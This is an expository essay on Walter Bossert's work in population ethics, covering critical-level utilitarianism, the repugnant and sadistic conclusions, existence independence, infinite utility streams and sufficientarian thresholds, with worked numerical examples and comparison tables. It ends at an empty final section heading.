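# Walter Bossert's population ethics: critical levels and thresholds

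## The problem of comparing populations of different sizes, up to 1990

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy and welfare economics that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. A health programme or a climate policy changes how well people live, how many people there will be and who they are. Economists have a large theory for comparing outcomes in which the same people exist. It goes back to Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), and with few exceptions it left out population size. In the 1970s and 1980s the British philosopher Derek Parfit showed that the most obvious extension, adding up everyone's well-being, has implications that very few people want to accept. His criticism set off a search for better principles, in which the economist Walter Bossert has taken part since 1990.

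In a 2000 interview with *L'Éconolien*, a newsletter of the Université de Montréal's economics department, Bossert traced his interest in the subject to an undergraduate course at Karlsruhe, in Germany. The course was on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine the interests or judgments of individuals into a judgment for society. He took a master's degree at the University of British Columbia under Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson, who later became his co-authors, then returned to Karlsruhe and finished a doctorate in 1988. He taught at British Columbia, then at Waterloo from 1991 and Nottingham from 1997, and became a full professor at Montréal in April 2000. He is still there, according to EconPapers' *Details about Walter Bossert*, a profile last updated in February 2026. Most of the work listed there is on other subjects, such as voting rules, rational choice,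 inequality and economic insecurity. In the 2000 interview he counted himself among the utilitarians, and said it was absurd to ignore the effect of medical spending, or of foreign aid for schools and clinics, on population growth.

### Lifetime utility and the neutral life

The principles Bossert studies are welfarist, meaning that they rank outcomes using only information about how well each life goes for the person living it. A single number, lifetime utility, represents how well a whole life goes.

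With a fixed population, it hardly matters where zero lies on this scale. Adding 10 to everyone's utility in two outcomes with a hundred people each raises both totals by 1,000. If one outcome has a hundred people and the other has two hundred, the same shift adds 1,000 to one total and 2,000 to the other, which can reverse the ranking. Zero therefore needs a meaning, and *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) follows the usual practice of putting it at neutrality. A neutral life is as good, for the person living it, as a life without any experiences. A life above zero is, as a whole, worth living, and a life below zero is not.

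This comparison is between a life and a blank life, not between living and never existing. Blackorby and colleagues argue that people who do not exist have no interests, so it makes no sense to say that someone with a utility of 50 gained 50 by coming into existence. Someone who survives a dangerous illness does gain, because the illness affects how long their life lasts, not whether they ever exist.

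The outcomes are complete histories of the world, from the remote past to the distant future, because comparing single years or generations, though easier, can give grotesque results. If we ranked states of the world by average well-being this year, for example, painlessly killing everyone below the average would count as an improvement, as long as nobody else was worse off for it. In a complete history, the people killed still count among those who ever live. The killing shortens their lives, and it lowers the lifetime utility of those whose lives would have continued to go well.

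### Two simple principles and three tests

Total utilitarianism, which Bossert's earlier papers call classical utilitarianism, ranks outcomes by the sum of lifetime utilities. Average utilitarianism ranks them by that sum divided by the number of people who ever live. The two rank outcomes the same way when the population is fixed, but they can disagree when its size varies. For example, adding one person at utility 5 to ten people at 10 raises the total from 100 to 105 but lowers the average from 10 to about 9.5.

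Parfit objects that total utilitarianism implies the repugnant conclusion, which is that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely above neutral is better. If n people each have a high utility ξ and m people each have a tiny positive utility ε, the second population has the larger total when m exceeds nξ/ε. For example, ten billion people at a utility of 100 have a total utility of one trillion. A little over a trillion people at 1 have a larger total, and so do a little over ten trillion people at 0.1.

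Average utilitarianism avoids this, since an average of 100 is better than an average of 1 at any population size. But it has other defects, serious enough that population ethicists almost universally reject it, as Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) write in *Population ethics with thresholds*. Consider two people with utilities of 6 and −14, whose average is −4. Adding a third person at −2, whose life is not worth living, raises the average to about −3.3 and so counts as an improvement. Average utilitarianism also ranks one very happy person alone in the universe above any number of people who are all very slightly less well off.

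The mere-addition principle also comes from Parfit. It requires that adding people with lives above neutral, without affecting anyone else, never makes an outcome worse. Total utilitarianism satisfies this principle because each added life increases the sum, but average utilitarianism violates it, as with the person at 5 in the example above.

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius later gave the remaining test its name. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) set out to show that every principle meeting a few reasonable conditions has at least one counterintuitive implication. One such implication is the sadistic conclusion, that adding people with lives below neutral can be better than adding people with lives above neutral. Total utilitarianism avoids it, but average utilitarianism again fails. Suppose ten people are at 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers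 the average to 9, while adding ten people at 1 lowers it to 5.5, so average utilitarianism ranks adding the one bad life as better.

Whether a principle avoids the sadistic conclusion can depend on which definition is used. In 2001 Blackorby and colleagues used a definition that compares whole populations. Under it, a principle fails if, for every population of equally bad lives, it ranks as worse some larger population whose lives are all above neutral. Average utilitarianism passes, because a population of positive lives always has a positive average. In 2025 Bossert and his newer co-authors used the definition that compares additions to an existing population, which average utilitarianism fails.

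### The critical level

In 1984, the year of Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*, Bossert's two teachers proposed a way out. Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, used the tools of social choice theory to derive a class of criteria from axioms. In the simplest member of the class, critical-level utilitarianism, the value of an outcome with n people is

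(u_1 − α) + (u_2 − α) + … + (u_n − α),

or, in short, the sum of (u_i − α). Here u_i is the lifetime utility of person i and α is a fixed number, the critical level. A person added at exactly α, with everyone else unaffected, contributes zero and makes the outcome neither better nor worse. If α is zero, the formula is total utilitarianism. If two outcomes have the same number of people, the αs cancel and the ranking is the ordinary utilitarian one, so the critical level does its work only when numbers differ. The wider class, critical-level generalized utilitarianism, applies the same idea to transformed utilities, which allows extra weight for the worse off.

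A positive α blocks the repugnant conclusion because a life barely above neutral then lowers the sum. Take α = 2. Ten billion people at 100 contribute 98 each, for a total of 980 billion. A trillion people at 1 contribute −1 each, for a total of −1 trillion, and adding more of them lowers the total further. In general, when ε is below α, m(ε − α) is negative for every m and falls as m grows, while n(ξ − α) is positive for any ξ above α.

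Any positive α, however small, is enough for this purpose. But a large enough population with lives just above α still outranks a smaller one with much better lives. With α = 2, each person at 3 adds 1 to the total, so a little over 980 billion of them outrank the ten billion at 100. Whether that is acceptable depends on how good a life just above the critical level is. Someone who finds this ranking nearly as repugnant as the original has a reason to set α higher.

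Blackorby and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit that illustrates the role of α on a smaller scale. A single parent has a disabled child whose lifetime utility will be 0 without extra resources. If the parent spends the resources on this child, the parent's utility is 6 and the child's is 5. If the parent instead has a second child and spends the resources on that child, the parent's utility is 6, the first child's is 0 and the second child's is 6.

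| Principle | One child (6, 5) | Two children (6, 0, 6) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 11 | 12 | Two children |
| Average utilitarianism | 5.5 | 4 | One child |
| Critical level, α = 1 | 9 | 9 | Equally good |
| Critical level, α = 2 | 7 | 6 | One child |

Many people think the parent should help the child who already exists, but total utilitarianism gives the opposite answer. The critical-level formula assigns 11 − 2α to the one-child outcome and 12 − 3α to the two-child outcome, so the one-child outcome ranks higher whenever α exceeds 1. The second child adds 6 units of utility and leaves the first child with 5 fewer, a net gain of 1, from which the formula subtracts α for the extra person. The example is weak evidence for the critical-level approach in particular, since averaging ranks the two outcomes the same way. It does suggest that anyone who shares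 the common reaction and still wants to sum utilities needs a critical level some way above neutral.

The formula subtracts the critical level α from good lives too, which has troubling results when α is high. If α = 30, one person at −30, whose life is well below neutral, scores −60. Four people at 10, all with lives worth living, score −20 each and −80 together, so the one miserable life ranks above the four decent ones. (Three people at 10 would tie with it.) Because the formula is a sum, the ranking is the same when these people join any existing population, so this is the sadistic conclusion on either definition.

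Lowering α does not remove the problem. Adding a life at −b subtracts b + α from the value of an outcome, while adding m lives at some ε between zero and α subtracts m(α − ε), which exceeds b + α when m is large enough. With α = 2, adding 33 people at a utility of 1 ranks below adding one person at −30. The mere-addition principle also fails, since adding even one person between neutral and α lowers the value. A positive critical level therefore fails two tests that total utilitarianism passes, but it avoids the repugnant conclusion, which total utilitarianism does not. Bossert and his co-authors later judged this trade-off worthwhile.

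### Bossert's maximin ordering

Bossert first published on the subject in 1990, in two papers, neither of them about critical-level sums. *Social evaluation with variable population size* proposed an alternative concept for such evaluations. *Maximin welfare orderings with variable population size* is a seven-page note on maximin, the rule that ranks outcomes by the position of the worst-off person and that economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls. Bossert began with the question of how to treat the addition of one person to a society. He combined an axiom on that point with several well-established axioms for fixed populations and proved that together they characterize a maximin ordering.

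Population size does not affect this ordering, which ranks the outcome with the higher minimum as better. In Parfit's family example, the worst-off person is at 5 with one child and at 0 with two, so the one-child outcome is better, and there is no need to choose an α. The four people at 10 now rank above the one at −30. Maximin also avoids the repugnant conclusion, because no number of people at 1 can raise the minimum to 100. It avoids the sadistic conclusion too, because adding people above neutral never leaves the worst-off person lower than adding people below neutral would. But it fails on mere addition, since adding one person at 5 to a world of ten people at 10 lowers the minimum from 10 to 5.

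The rule achieves this good score by discarding nearly all the information in an outcome. If the worst-off person is at 10, adding a billion people at 100 makes the outcome no better. If the worst-off person is at −10, adding a billion people at −5 makes it no worse, although none of those lives is worth living. The economist Stéphane Zuber objects in *Population-adjusted egalitarianism* (2018) that the rule ranks any population below a single person whose utility is higher than that of the population's worst-off member. For example, it ranks a world with ten billion people at 100 and one person at 10 below a world with only one person, at 11.

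Zuber's modification still focuses on the worst off but also lets population size affect the ranking. Where the minimum is positive, Zuber multiplies it by a weight that starts at 1 for a single person and may rise with population size. If the weight for the ten billion and one people is 2, their minimum of 10 counts as 20, and they rank above the single person at 11. If every weight is 1, the result is Bossert's 1990 ordering.

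## The case for a fixed critical level, 1995 to 2007

Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts the same critical level, α, from the utility of every life, however many people ever live. It is not obvious that this level should be constant. Under average utilitarianism, the utility at which adding one more person makes no difference is the current average, so the critical level varies between populations. Between 1995 and 2007, Bossert, Blackorby and Donaldson argued in a series of papers that the critical level should be constant and above neutral. Their book *Population issues in social-choice theory, welfare economics and ethics* (2005) covers the main classes of principles, uncertain outcomes, incomplete rankings and applications.

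### Four basic axioms and a long-dead mathematician

An axiom here is a condition that any acceptable ranking should meet. Blackorby and colleagues start from four:

- **Strong Pareto.** Take two outcomes with the same people. If everyone is equally well off in both, the outcomes are equally good. If nobody is worse off in the first and somebody is better off, the first is better.
- **Continuity.** With a fixed population, trade-offs are gradual, without sudden jumps from better to worse.
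- **Anonymity.** Swapping which person has which utility makes no difference.
- **Existence of critical levels.** For every outcome there is some utility at which an added person leaves it exactly as good as before.

Average utilitarianism passes all four. Bossert's 1990 maximin ordering fails strong Pareto, because making everyone except the worst-off person better off does not count as an improvement.

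The argument relies most on a fifth condition, existence independence. In Parfit's family example, a parent chooses between having one child (utilities 6 and 5) and two (6, 0 and 6). Blackorby and colleagues add Euclid, who is long dead and whose utility is the same whatever the parent does. If the parent ranks outcomes by average utility, they would have to find out how Euclid's life went before deciding whether to have a second child. If his utility was 4, the averages are 5 with one child and 4 with two, so having one child is better. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so having two is better.

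Existence independence rules this out by requiring that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on the existence or utility of people who are equally well off in both. A weaker condition, utility independence, lets the parent ignore how well Euclid lived but not whether he lived.

In another of their examples, a group of humans leaves Earth, drifts through space for generations and settles a distant planet. The colonists lose contact with Earth, and neither group can affect the other. Under existence independence, the colonists can make decisions without considering Earth. Under utility independence alone, they may need to know how many people ever live on Earth. If they use average utility, they also need to know how well those people live.

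Blackorby and colleagues also argue, on practical grounds, that information about the long dead and about unaffected people in the far future is very hard to get. This argument is weaker than the ethical one, since missing information could be a reason to estimate it rather than to change one's view of what is good. They also grant that someone could defend utility independence by holding that the total number of people who ever live matters in itself.

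### From independence to a single number

*Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, a draft handbook chapter by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), proves in a few lines that existence independence implies that the critical level is constant.

1. By definition, v plus a person at c is exactly as good as v.
2. Add any other population w to both sides. Its members are equally well off in both outcomes, so w, v and the person at c together are exactly as good as w and v.
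3. The members of v are now equally well off on both sides too, so remove them. What remains is that w plus a person at c is exactly as good as w.

So c is also the critical level for w, which could be any population at all.

For populations of the same size, independence and the basic axioms imply that outcomes are ranked by the sum of utilities, possibly after transforming them. Populations of different sizes can be compared by adding people at the critical level to the smaller one, which by definition leaves the outcome equally good. With a critical level of α = 2 and no transformation, the one-child family (6, 5) is as good as (6, 5, 2), which has a sum of 13. This is better than the two-child family, which has a sum of 12. The critical-level generalized utilitarian principles are the only ones that satisfy the four basic axioms and existence independence.

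This theorem leaves the value of α open. The argument for a positive α comes from the repugnant conclusion, and Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, show that their formula is not the only one that must give something up to avoid it. Pareto plus, a stronger relative of the mere-addition principle, says that adding a person above neutral always makes an outcome better. If ten people are at 100, then adding 2,000 people at 0.5 is an improvement by Pareto plus. The average is now just under 1, and sharing the total equally makes things no worse, unless one favours inequality. Raising everyone to exactly 1 is a further improvement. So 2,010 people at 1 are better than ten at 100, and the same steps work for any other numbers.

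The three authors therefore give up Pareto plus. They object that it seems to attribute interests to people who do not exist. But someone can think that more good lives make a world better without thinking that anyone gains by being created, so the objection removes one motive for the axiom but not others. In place of Pareto plus, they discuss the negative expansion principle, that adding a person whose life is below neutral, with nobody else affected, always makes an outcome worse.

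### Birth dates and discounting

Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert had reached the same formula earlier, in *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995), from what looks like a much weaker premise. Their axiom, independence of the utilities of the dead, lets a decision maker ignore people whose lives are over and were the same in both outcomes. A decision maker can therefore ignore Euclid, but not the people living on Earth while the colonists deliberate.

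Anyone who accepts strong Pareto and ignores the dead when comparing outcomes must also ignore everyone else who is unaffected. In this setting, strong Pareto depends only on lifetime utilities, so changing when someone is born, but not how well their life goes, leaves the outcome equally good. One can therefore move the births of all unaffected people to the remote past, where the axiom about the dead applies to them.

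The same feature of strong Pareto rules out discounting people's well-being by their date of birth. Suppose two outcomes differ only in whether one person is born in 2100 or 2200, and that person's lifetime utility is 50 in both. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the later life counts for about 37% as much, so the second outcome is ranked as worse. But everyone is equally well off in both outcomes, so strong Pareto requires them to be equally good.

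A discounter therefore has to weaken strong Pareto. *Birth-date dependent population ethics* (1997) does this and characterizes versions of the critical-level principles that allow discounting. The discounter must then accept that one outcome can be worse than another even though the same people live equally good lives in both.

A related result from 1996 is less favorable to the critical-level view. Blackorby and colleagues consider a model in which people have a utility in each period of their lives. They report that if one can rank futures without looking at past utilities, and these rankings must agree with the ranking of complete histories, then (with some other axioms) α must be zero, which brings back the repugnant conclusion. To keep α positive, one must give up this stricter separation of past and future or one of the other axioms.

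### Critical levels that depend on population size

Utility independence without existence independence allows the critical level to vary with the number of people, though not with how well they live. The value of an outcome is then

(u_1 − c_0) + (u_2 − c_1) + … + (u_n − c_(n−1)),

where c_n is the critical level for adding someone to a population of n. A principle of this kind could treat extra people as total utilitarianism does while the population is small and demand better lives once it is large.

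Blackorby and colleagues show that if the critical level varies with population size, facts about the long dead can change whether a parent should have one child or two. Suppose the critical level is 0 for populations of up to three and 9 for larger ones. Counting Euclid, the one-child outcome has three people and the two-child outcome has four. Nothing is subtracted from either total, so the two-child outcome is better by 12 to 11, leaving out Euclid's utility, which is the same in both. Now suppose we discover that Euclid had an identical twin whose life went exactly as well. The two-child outcome then has five people, and 9 is subtracted for the fifth. The one-child outcome is now better by 11 to 3, leaving out both brothers' utilities.

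These principles also attach moral importance to particular population sizes. Blackorby and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could choose those sizes without thinking about the carrying capacity of the solar system or the universe. Choosing them that way would confuse what is valuable with what is possible.

### Uncertain outcomes

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1998), in *Uncertainty and critical-level population principles*, extend the formula to population decisions with uncertain results. In each state of the world, everyone who lives contributes their utility minus the critical level, with both transformed in the generalized version. Someone who never lives in that state contributes nothing. The principle weights these contributions by the probability of each state and adds them up. With a critical level of α = 2, a 50% chance that one extra person lives with a utility of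 10 adds 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 4.

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a rational attitude to risk supports utilitarianism. Blackorby and colleagues prove a version of this for fixed populations in their handbook chapter. Suppose that individuals and society both evaluate risky prospects by expected utility, using the same probabilities. Suppose also that the social ranking depends only on people's expected utilities, treats people impartially, and favours a prospect that is better for everyone. Then society must rank prospects by the sum of expected utilities.

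An example shows why this leaves no room for extra weight on the worse off. A coin toss will give one of two people a utility of 100 and the other 0, so each expects 50, while the alternative gives each of them 49 for certain. The toss is the better prospect for both. But an evaluator who gives extra weight to the worse off by adding up the square roots of utilities gets 10 however the coin lands and 14 for the certain option, and so chooses the prospect that is worse for both people.

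The theorem requires the utilities that measure well-being to be the same ones whose expected value guides choice under risk. Without that assumption, the other conditions contradict each other. Judging how people actually end up, instead of what they could expect beforehand, also avoids the contradiction. The fixed-population result favours plain sums of utilities over sums of transformed utilities, but it does not determine α, which cancels when the populations compared are the same size. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* (2003) and a 2007 successor extended the theorem to variable populations.

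### The impossibility theorem

Blackorby and colleagues want a principle that satisfies the four basic axioms and utility independence, has no negative critical levels, and avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. They state a theorem that no such principle exists. They exclude negative critical levels because these would make it good to add some people whose lives are not worth living. In the theorem, they use their definition of the sadistic conclusion that compares whole populations.

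Under utility independence, critical levels can depend only on population size or be constant. To avoid the repugnant conclusion, they must not shrink to zero as the population grows, so the total amount subtracted grows without limit. For any group of people with bad lives, there is therefore a second population large enough for the subtraction to outweigh the badness of the first group's lives. If the second population's utilities are positive but so close to zero that they add almost nothing, it ranks below the first, even though everyone in it has a life worth living.

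| Principle | Utility independence | Existence independence | No negative critical levels | Avoids repugnant conclusion | Avoids sadistic conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Average utilitarianism | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed positive critical level | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Critical level that rises with population | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
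| Restricted critical level | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anyone willing to accept the repugnant conclusion can adopt total utilitarianism, which meets every other requirement. Avoiding that conclusion is a widely but not universally accepted requirement, according to *Revisiting variable value population principles*. Bossert and his co-authors insist on avoiding it and accept the sadistic conclusion instead.

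They give two reasons. The first is that the sadistic conclusion follows from a judgment they have already made. If each additional life at 1 makes the world slightly worse, then enough of them must make it worse than any given group of bad lives would. This explains the conclusion well, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that lives at 1 make the world worse. The second reason is that the conclusion should seldom affect which option is best. If some available outcome has an average above the critical level, it is better than every outcome with an average below that level, so how two outcomes below the level compare does not affect which option is best.

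The last row of the table, restricted critical-level utilitarianism, is a principle they devised for people who disagree. It sorts outcomes into three tiers by average utility and uses a different measure in each: the critical-level formula if the average is above α, average utility if it is positive but no higher than α, and total utility if it is zero or negative. Every outcome in a higher tier ranks above every outcome in a lower one, so a population of good lives always ranks above a population of bad ones.

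The drawback is that the ranking again depends on Euclid's well-being. With α = 2 and Euclid at 10, the one-child outcome scores 15 and the two-child outcome 14 (the 2001 paper misprints the second figure as 18). With Euclid at −14, both averages are negative and two children are better. Blackorby and colleagues would rather keep existence independence. They also suspect that decision makers would have to act as if it held, because they lack information about everyone else.

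The restricted principle also achieves less than it appears to in the table. Arrhenius's 2000 definition concerned additions to an existing population, and the restricted principle fails under that definition too. With α = 2, a population of ten people at 100 has a value of 980. Adding one person at −1 lowers this to 977, while adding ten people at 1 lowers it to 970. Average utility stays far above 2 in both cases, so adding the bad life is better under both the restricted and unrestricted principles. The example also weakens the claim that a high average removes the problem, since it does so only if adding nobody, or adding people with better lives, is an option.

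### One bad thing and another

Sreenivasan Subramanian (2023), in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics*, argues that the sadistic conclusion sounds worse than it is. Anyone who finds the repugnant conclusion repugnant already thinks it is in some way bad to create huge numbers of lives barely worth living, so the critical-level principle implies only that one bad thing is less bad than another. Subramanian borrows an example from Stuart Armstrong, who compares a large permanent underclass, whose lives are barely worth living, with a single victim whose life falls just short of that. Preferring the second does not seem monstrous.

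That defence is convincing when the bad lives are few and only slightly bad. But Elliott Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, states the conclusion without those limits, as the claim that every population of awful lives is better than some population of good ones. With α = 2, ten billion people at −100 have a value of −1.02 trillion. A population of slightly more than 1.02 trillion people at 1 ranks lower, although all of them have lives worth living. Defending this ranking means calling ten billion lives of torment "less bad", which is much harder to accept.

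Subramanian suggests a compromise, setting α somewhere between the level at which a life is better than barely worth living and the level at which it is decent. This may be a sensible way to choose α, but any positive value still leads to the sadistic conclusion.

Subramanian is more worried that the formula may give too much power to the best off. One enormously well-off person can outrank a larger group who are all very well off. Total utilitarianism has the same feature, but a high critical level strengthens it. To outrank ten people at 100, a single person needs a utility above 1,000 if the critical level α is zero, but only above 190 if α is 90.

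### Objections to having a single level

Some of Thornley's other objections apply whatever the critical level, α, is. Two lives can differ only by the pain of two hangnails, with one just above α and the other just below. A fixed critical level implies that enough lives of the first kind are better than any population of wonderful lives, and that enough of the second kind are worse than any population of awful lives. The first implication is hard to believe if α is low, and the second is hard to believe if α is high.

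Thornley also points out that a single life just above the critical level is better than any number of lives just below it, even if they differ by only one hangnail. A hangnail should hardly matter in a long, eventful life. For any one life, the formula treats the difference as tiny. With α = 2, a life at 2.01 adds 0.01 and a life at 1.99 subtracts 0.01. The result looks extreme because the number of people is unlimited, and total utilitarianism has the same implication at zero. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt all principles with a single critical level, but it gives little reason to prefer zero to a positive level.

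Williamson (2021), in *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism*, raises an objection that applies especially to positive critical levels. It concerns populations with several species, which Blackorby and colleagues left aside for simplicity, though they said their principles could extend to other sentient animals. Williamson argues that using one critical level for all species causes problems, and so does using a separate level for each. Suppose the best life a mouse can have is 5. If α is 10 for everyone, even a mouse with the best possible life makes the world worse. If α is 10 for humans and 1 for mice, a mouse at 3 improves the world while a human at 8 makes it worse. Separate levels are also hard to reconcile with the impartiality behind anonymity, since equal utilities no longer count equally. Total utilitarianism avoids this choice by using zero for every species.

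Thornley's remaining objection is that a single level makes every pair of populations comparable. Suppose neither a population of ten wonderful lives nor one of 100 very good lives seems better than the other. If they were equally good, adding another very good life to the 100 should make that population better than the ten, but many people don't think it does. Perhaps neither population is at least as good as the other. No choice of α allows for that, because the formula assigns each population a number, and any two numbers can be ranked or are equal.

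## Infinite futures and priority for those without enough, 2004 to 2025

The critical-level formula gives a population a number only if finitely many people ever live. Suppose that generations never end, and that each has a utility of 1 in one outcome and 2 in another. Both totals are infinite, so they do not distinguish the outcomes, even though every generation is better off in the second. Subtracting a critical level α from each utility does not help, because both sums are still infinite when α = 0.5 and are minus infinity when α = 3. Discounting later generations can make the sums finite, but then a good life counts for less the later it is lived.

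### Ranking futures that never end

In *The possibility of ordering infinite utility streams*, Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2004) asked whether a ranking of infinite futures can treat generations equally. Yves Sprumont was Bossert's colleague in Montréal, and Kotaro Suzumura was an economist at Hitotsubashi University in Japan. The paper represents each future as an endless list of utilities, one for each generation. Every future contains the same generations, so the question of adding people does not arise.

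They start from the axioms of strong Pareto, applied to generations instead of people, and finite anonymity. Under finite anonymity, swapping utilities among finitely many generations leaves a future equally good.

Anonymity has to be limited to finite swaps. Raising the second generation from 0 to 1 in the future (1, 0, 1, 0, …) produces a better future by strong Pareto. But both futures contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so either can be rearranged into the other, and an axiom that allowed every rearrangement would make them equally good.

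Even with this restriction, the two axioms conflict with some common requirements. The economist Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no continuous ranking satisfies both axioms, and Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that no ranking satisfying both can be represented by a formula that gives each future a number. Bossert and colleagues drop continuity and the numerical formula because they consider them technical rather than ethical requirements. Lars-Gunnar Svensson had proved in 1980 that, without these requirements, some complete rankings satisfy both axioms. The 2004 paper identifies which of those rankings also satisfy a third axiom.

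The leximin and utilitarian rankings in the paper compare two futures by the same procedure. The first future is at least as good as the second if, for at least one generation n, it does at least as well up to n by a rule for finite populations, and every generation after n is at least as well off in it as in the second.

The choice of third axiom determines the rule. Under equity preference, raising a worse-off generation at the expense of a better-off one never makes a future worse, however small the gain or large the loss, as long as their order stays the same. This axiom leads to leximin, which compares the worst-off generations, then the second worst-off if those tie, and so on. A milder axiom covers only transfers in which one generation loses exactly what a worse-off one gains. In the published version of *Ordering infinite utility streams* (2007), Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura show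 that this axiom leads to extensions of the generalized Lorenz criterion, a standard tool for comparing income distributions. Under a third alternative, adding the same list of utilities to two futures that differ in only finitely many generations does not change their ranking. This axiom leads to utilitarian sums.

For example, the leximin rule ranks the future (2, 3, 5, 5, …) above (1, 100, 5, 5, …), because its worst-off generation is at 2 instead of 1. The utilitarian rule ranks (1, 100, 5, 5, …) higher, because its first two generations have a total of 101 instead of 5.

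Many pairs remain unranked. Neither rule can compare (1, 0, 1, 0, …) with (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because after any n each future is better for some later generations. Leximin also cannot rank (1, 1, 1, …) against (0, 2, 2, …). For every n, the lowest level among the first n generations is higher in the first future, but all later generations are better off in the second. The utilitarian rule ranks the second future higher because it passes the test from n = 2 on.

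To get complete rankings, Bossert and his co-authors use a theorem that goes back to Edward Szpilrajn in 1930. By this theorem, any quasi-ordering (a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked) can be extended to a complete ranking without reversing any existing comparison. The theorem guarantees only that such a ranking exists. It gives no formula for the missing comparisons, which can differ between extensions. For example, one complete leximin ranking puts (1, 1, 1, …) above (0, 2, 2, …) and another puts it below, though both satisfy all three axioms.

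The authors find their results encouraging because utilitarian rankings have problems only when futures differ in infinitely many generations. Choices whose effects eventually end therefore avoid these problems. For a choice that helps some generations and harms others forever, the axioms may not determine which option is better, and a proof that some complete ranking exists does not help anyone decide.

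### Two steps, two levels

Leximin gives absolute priority to the worst off, however well off they already are, whereas sufficientarianism gives priority only to people who do not have enough. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same. He proposed maximizing the number of people who reach a threshold.

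Counting heads in this way can favour the better off among the poor. In *Sufficientarianism* (2022), Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani give an example in which well-being runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 1/2. The headcount ranks two people at 5/8 and 0 above two people at 3/8 and 1/4, because one person in the first pair has enough. It also violates strong Pareto, since making someone better off makes no difference to the ranking unless it takes them across the threshold. The philosopher Roger Crisp suggested in 2003 that the distribution among people below the threshold should matter too.

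Bossert, Susumu Cato of the University of Tokyo and Kohei Kamaga of Sophia University turned this idea into a population principle. The simpler version, by Kamaga, Cato and Bossert (2021), in *Critical-level Sufficientarianism*, measures gains and losses from the threshold θ, which also serves as the critical level. The generalized version separates the two. It comes from Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, which the journal *Economic Theory* published in 2023. In its most natural form, it compares two outcomes in two steps:

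1. For each person below θ, take the shortfall g(θ) − g(u_i), where g is a transformation that gives extra weight to the worse off. The outcome with the smaller total shortfall is better, whatever happens to everyone else.
2. If the totals are equal, add up g(u_i) − g(α) for everyone at or above θ. The outcome with the larger sum is better.

The first step gives absolute priority to people below θ. The second applies critical-level generalized utilitarianism to everyone else. Suppose θ = 10 and α = 20, with g left out to keep the arithmetic simple. Three people at 8, 100 and 100 have a total shortfall of 2, while two people at 9 and 12 have a total shortfall of 1, so the second outcome is better. If the person at 8 were at 9 instead, the shortfalls would be equal, and the first outcome would be better because its second-step total is 160, compared with −8 for the other.

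The full class of principles also allows a fixed penalty for each person below θ, on top of the shortfall. As the penalty grows, the ranking approaches Frankfurt's headcount. Suppose θ is 10, shortfalls are squared, and a person at 10 gives half a unit to a person at 8. Without a penalty, the total falls from 4 to 2.5, which is an improvement. With a penalty of 2 per person below θ, the total rises from 6 to 6.5, because two people are now below the threshold. An axiom that favours equalizing transfers across the threshold rules out any such penalty.

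Whatever the penalty, the critical level cannot lie below the threshold. Suppose θ = 10 and α = 5, and start with one person at 3. Adding someone at 5 leaves the outcome equally good, by the definition of α, so by strong Pareto adding someone at 7 makes it better. Both people are below θ, so absolute priority extends this judgment to any outcomes with the same people below the threshold, and (3, 7, 50) is therefore better than (3, 20, 50). But raising one person from 7 to 20 turns the first outcome into the second, so by strong Pareto the second is better. This contradiction does not arise when α is at or above θ, because adding someone below the threshold then always makes an outcome worse.

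### Avoiding both conclusions

Theorem 4 of the generalized paper determines which members of the class avoid the repugnant and sadistic conclusions. The results depend on where θ and α lie relative to zero, the utility of a neutral life.

| Threshold θ | Critical level α | Avoids repugnant conclusion | Avoids sadistic conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | At or above θ | Yes | No |
| 0 | Above 0 | Yes | Yes |
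| 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Below 0 | Above 0 | Yes | No |
| Below 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Below 0 | Below 0 | No | No |

Only a threshold at neutrality combined with a critical level above it avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. If θ is 10, one person at −1 has a shortfall of 11 and twelve people at 9 have a total shortfall of 12, so adding the one bad life is better than adding the twelve good ones. If θ is −10 and α is 2, lives just above and just below neutral are compared only in the second step, where the critical-level formula leads to the sadistic conclusion. If θ is zero, lives below neutral count in the first step and lives above it do not, so adding bad lives always ranks below adding good ones. A positive α then blocks the repugnant conclusion in the second step, as it does in the ordinary critical-level formula.

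The simpler version cannot do this because its two levels are equal. Setting both at zero leads to the repugnant conclusion, and setting both above zero leads to the sadistic conclusion.

The generalized version avoids the earlier impossibility theorem by giving up continuity. It still violates the mere-addition principle, as the ordinary formula does when α is positive. Maximin and leximin also avoid both conclusions, but Bossert and colleagues point out that their ranking does so without focusing only on the worst off.

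Variable-value principles, under which the value of an extra life depends on how many other people there are, do less well. *Revisiting variable value population principles* proves that, under a mild condition on how these principles behave in the limit, any that avoid the repugnant conclusion imply the sadistic conclusion and violate mere addition. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) add that, on plausible assumptions about past and future populations, two leading variable-value principles come close to total utilitarianism if they satisfy even a very weak form of mere addition.

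### The price of absolute priority

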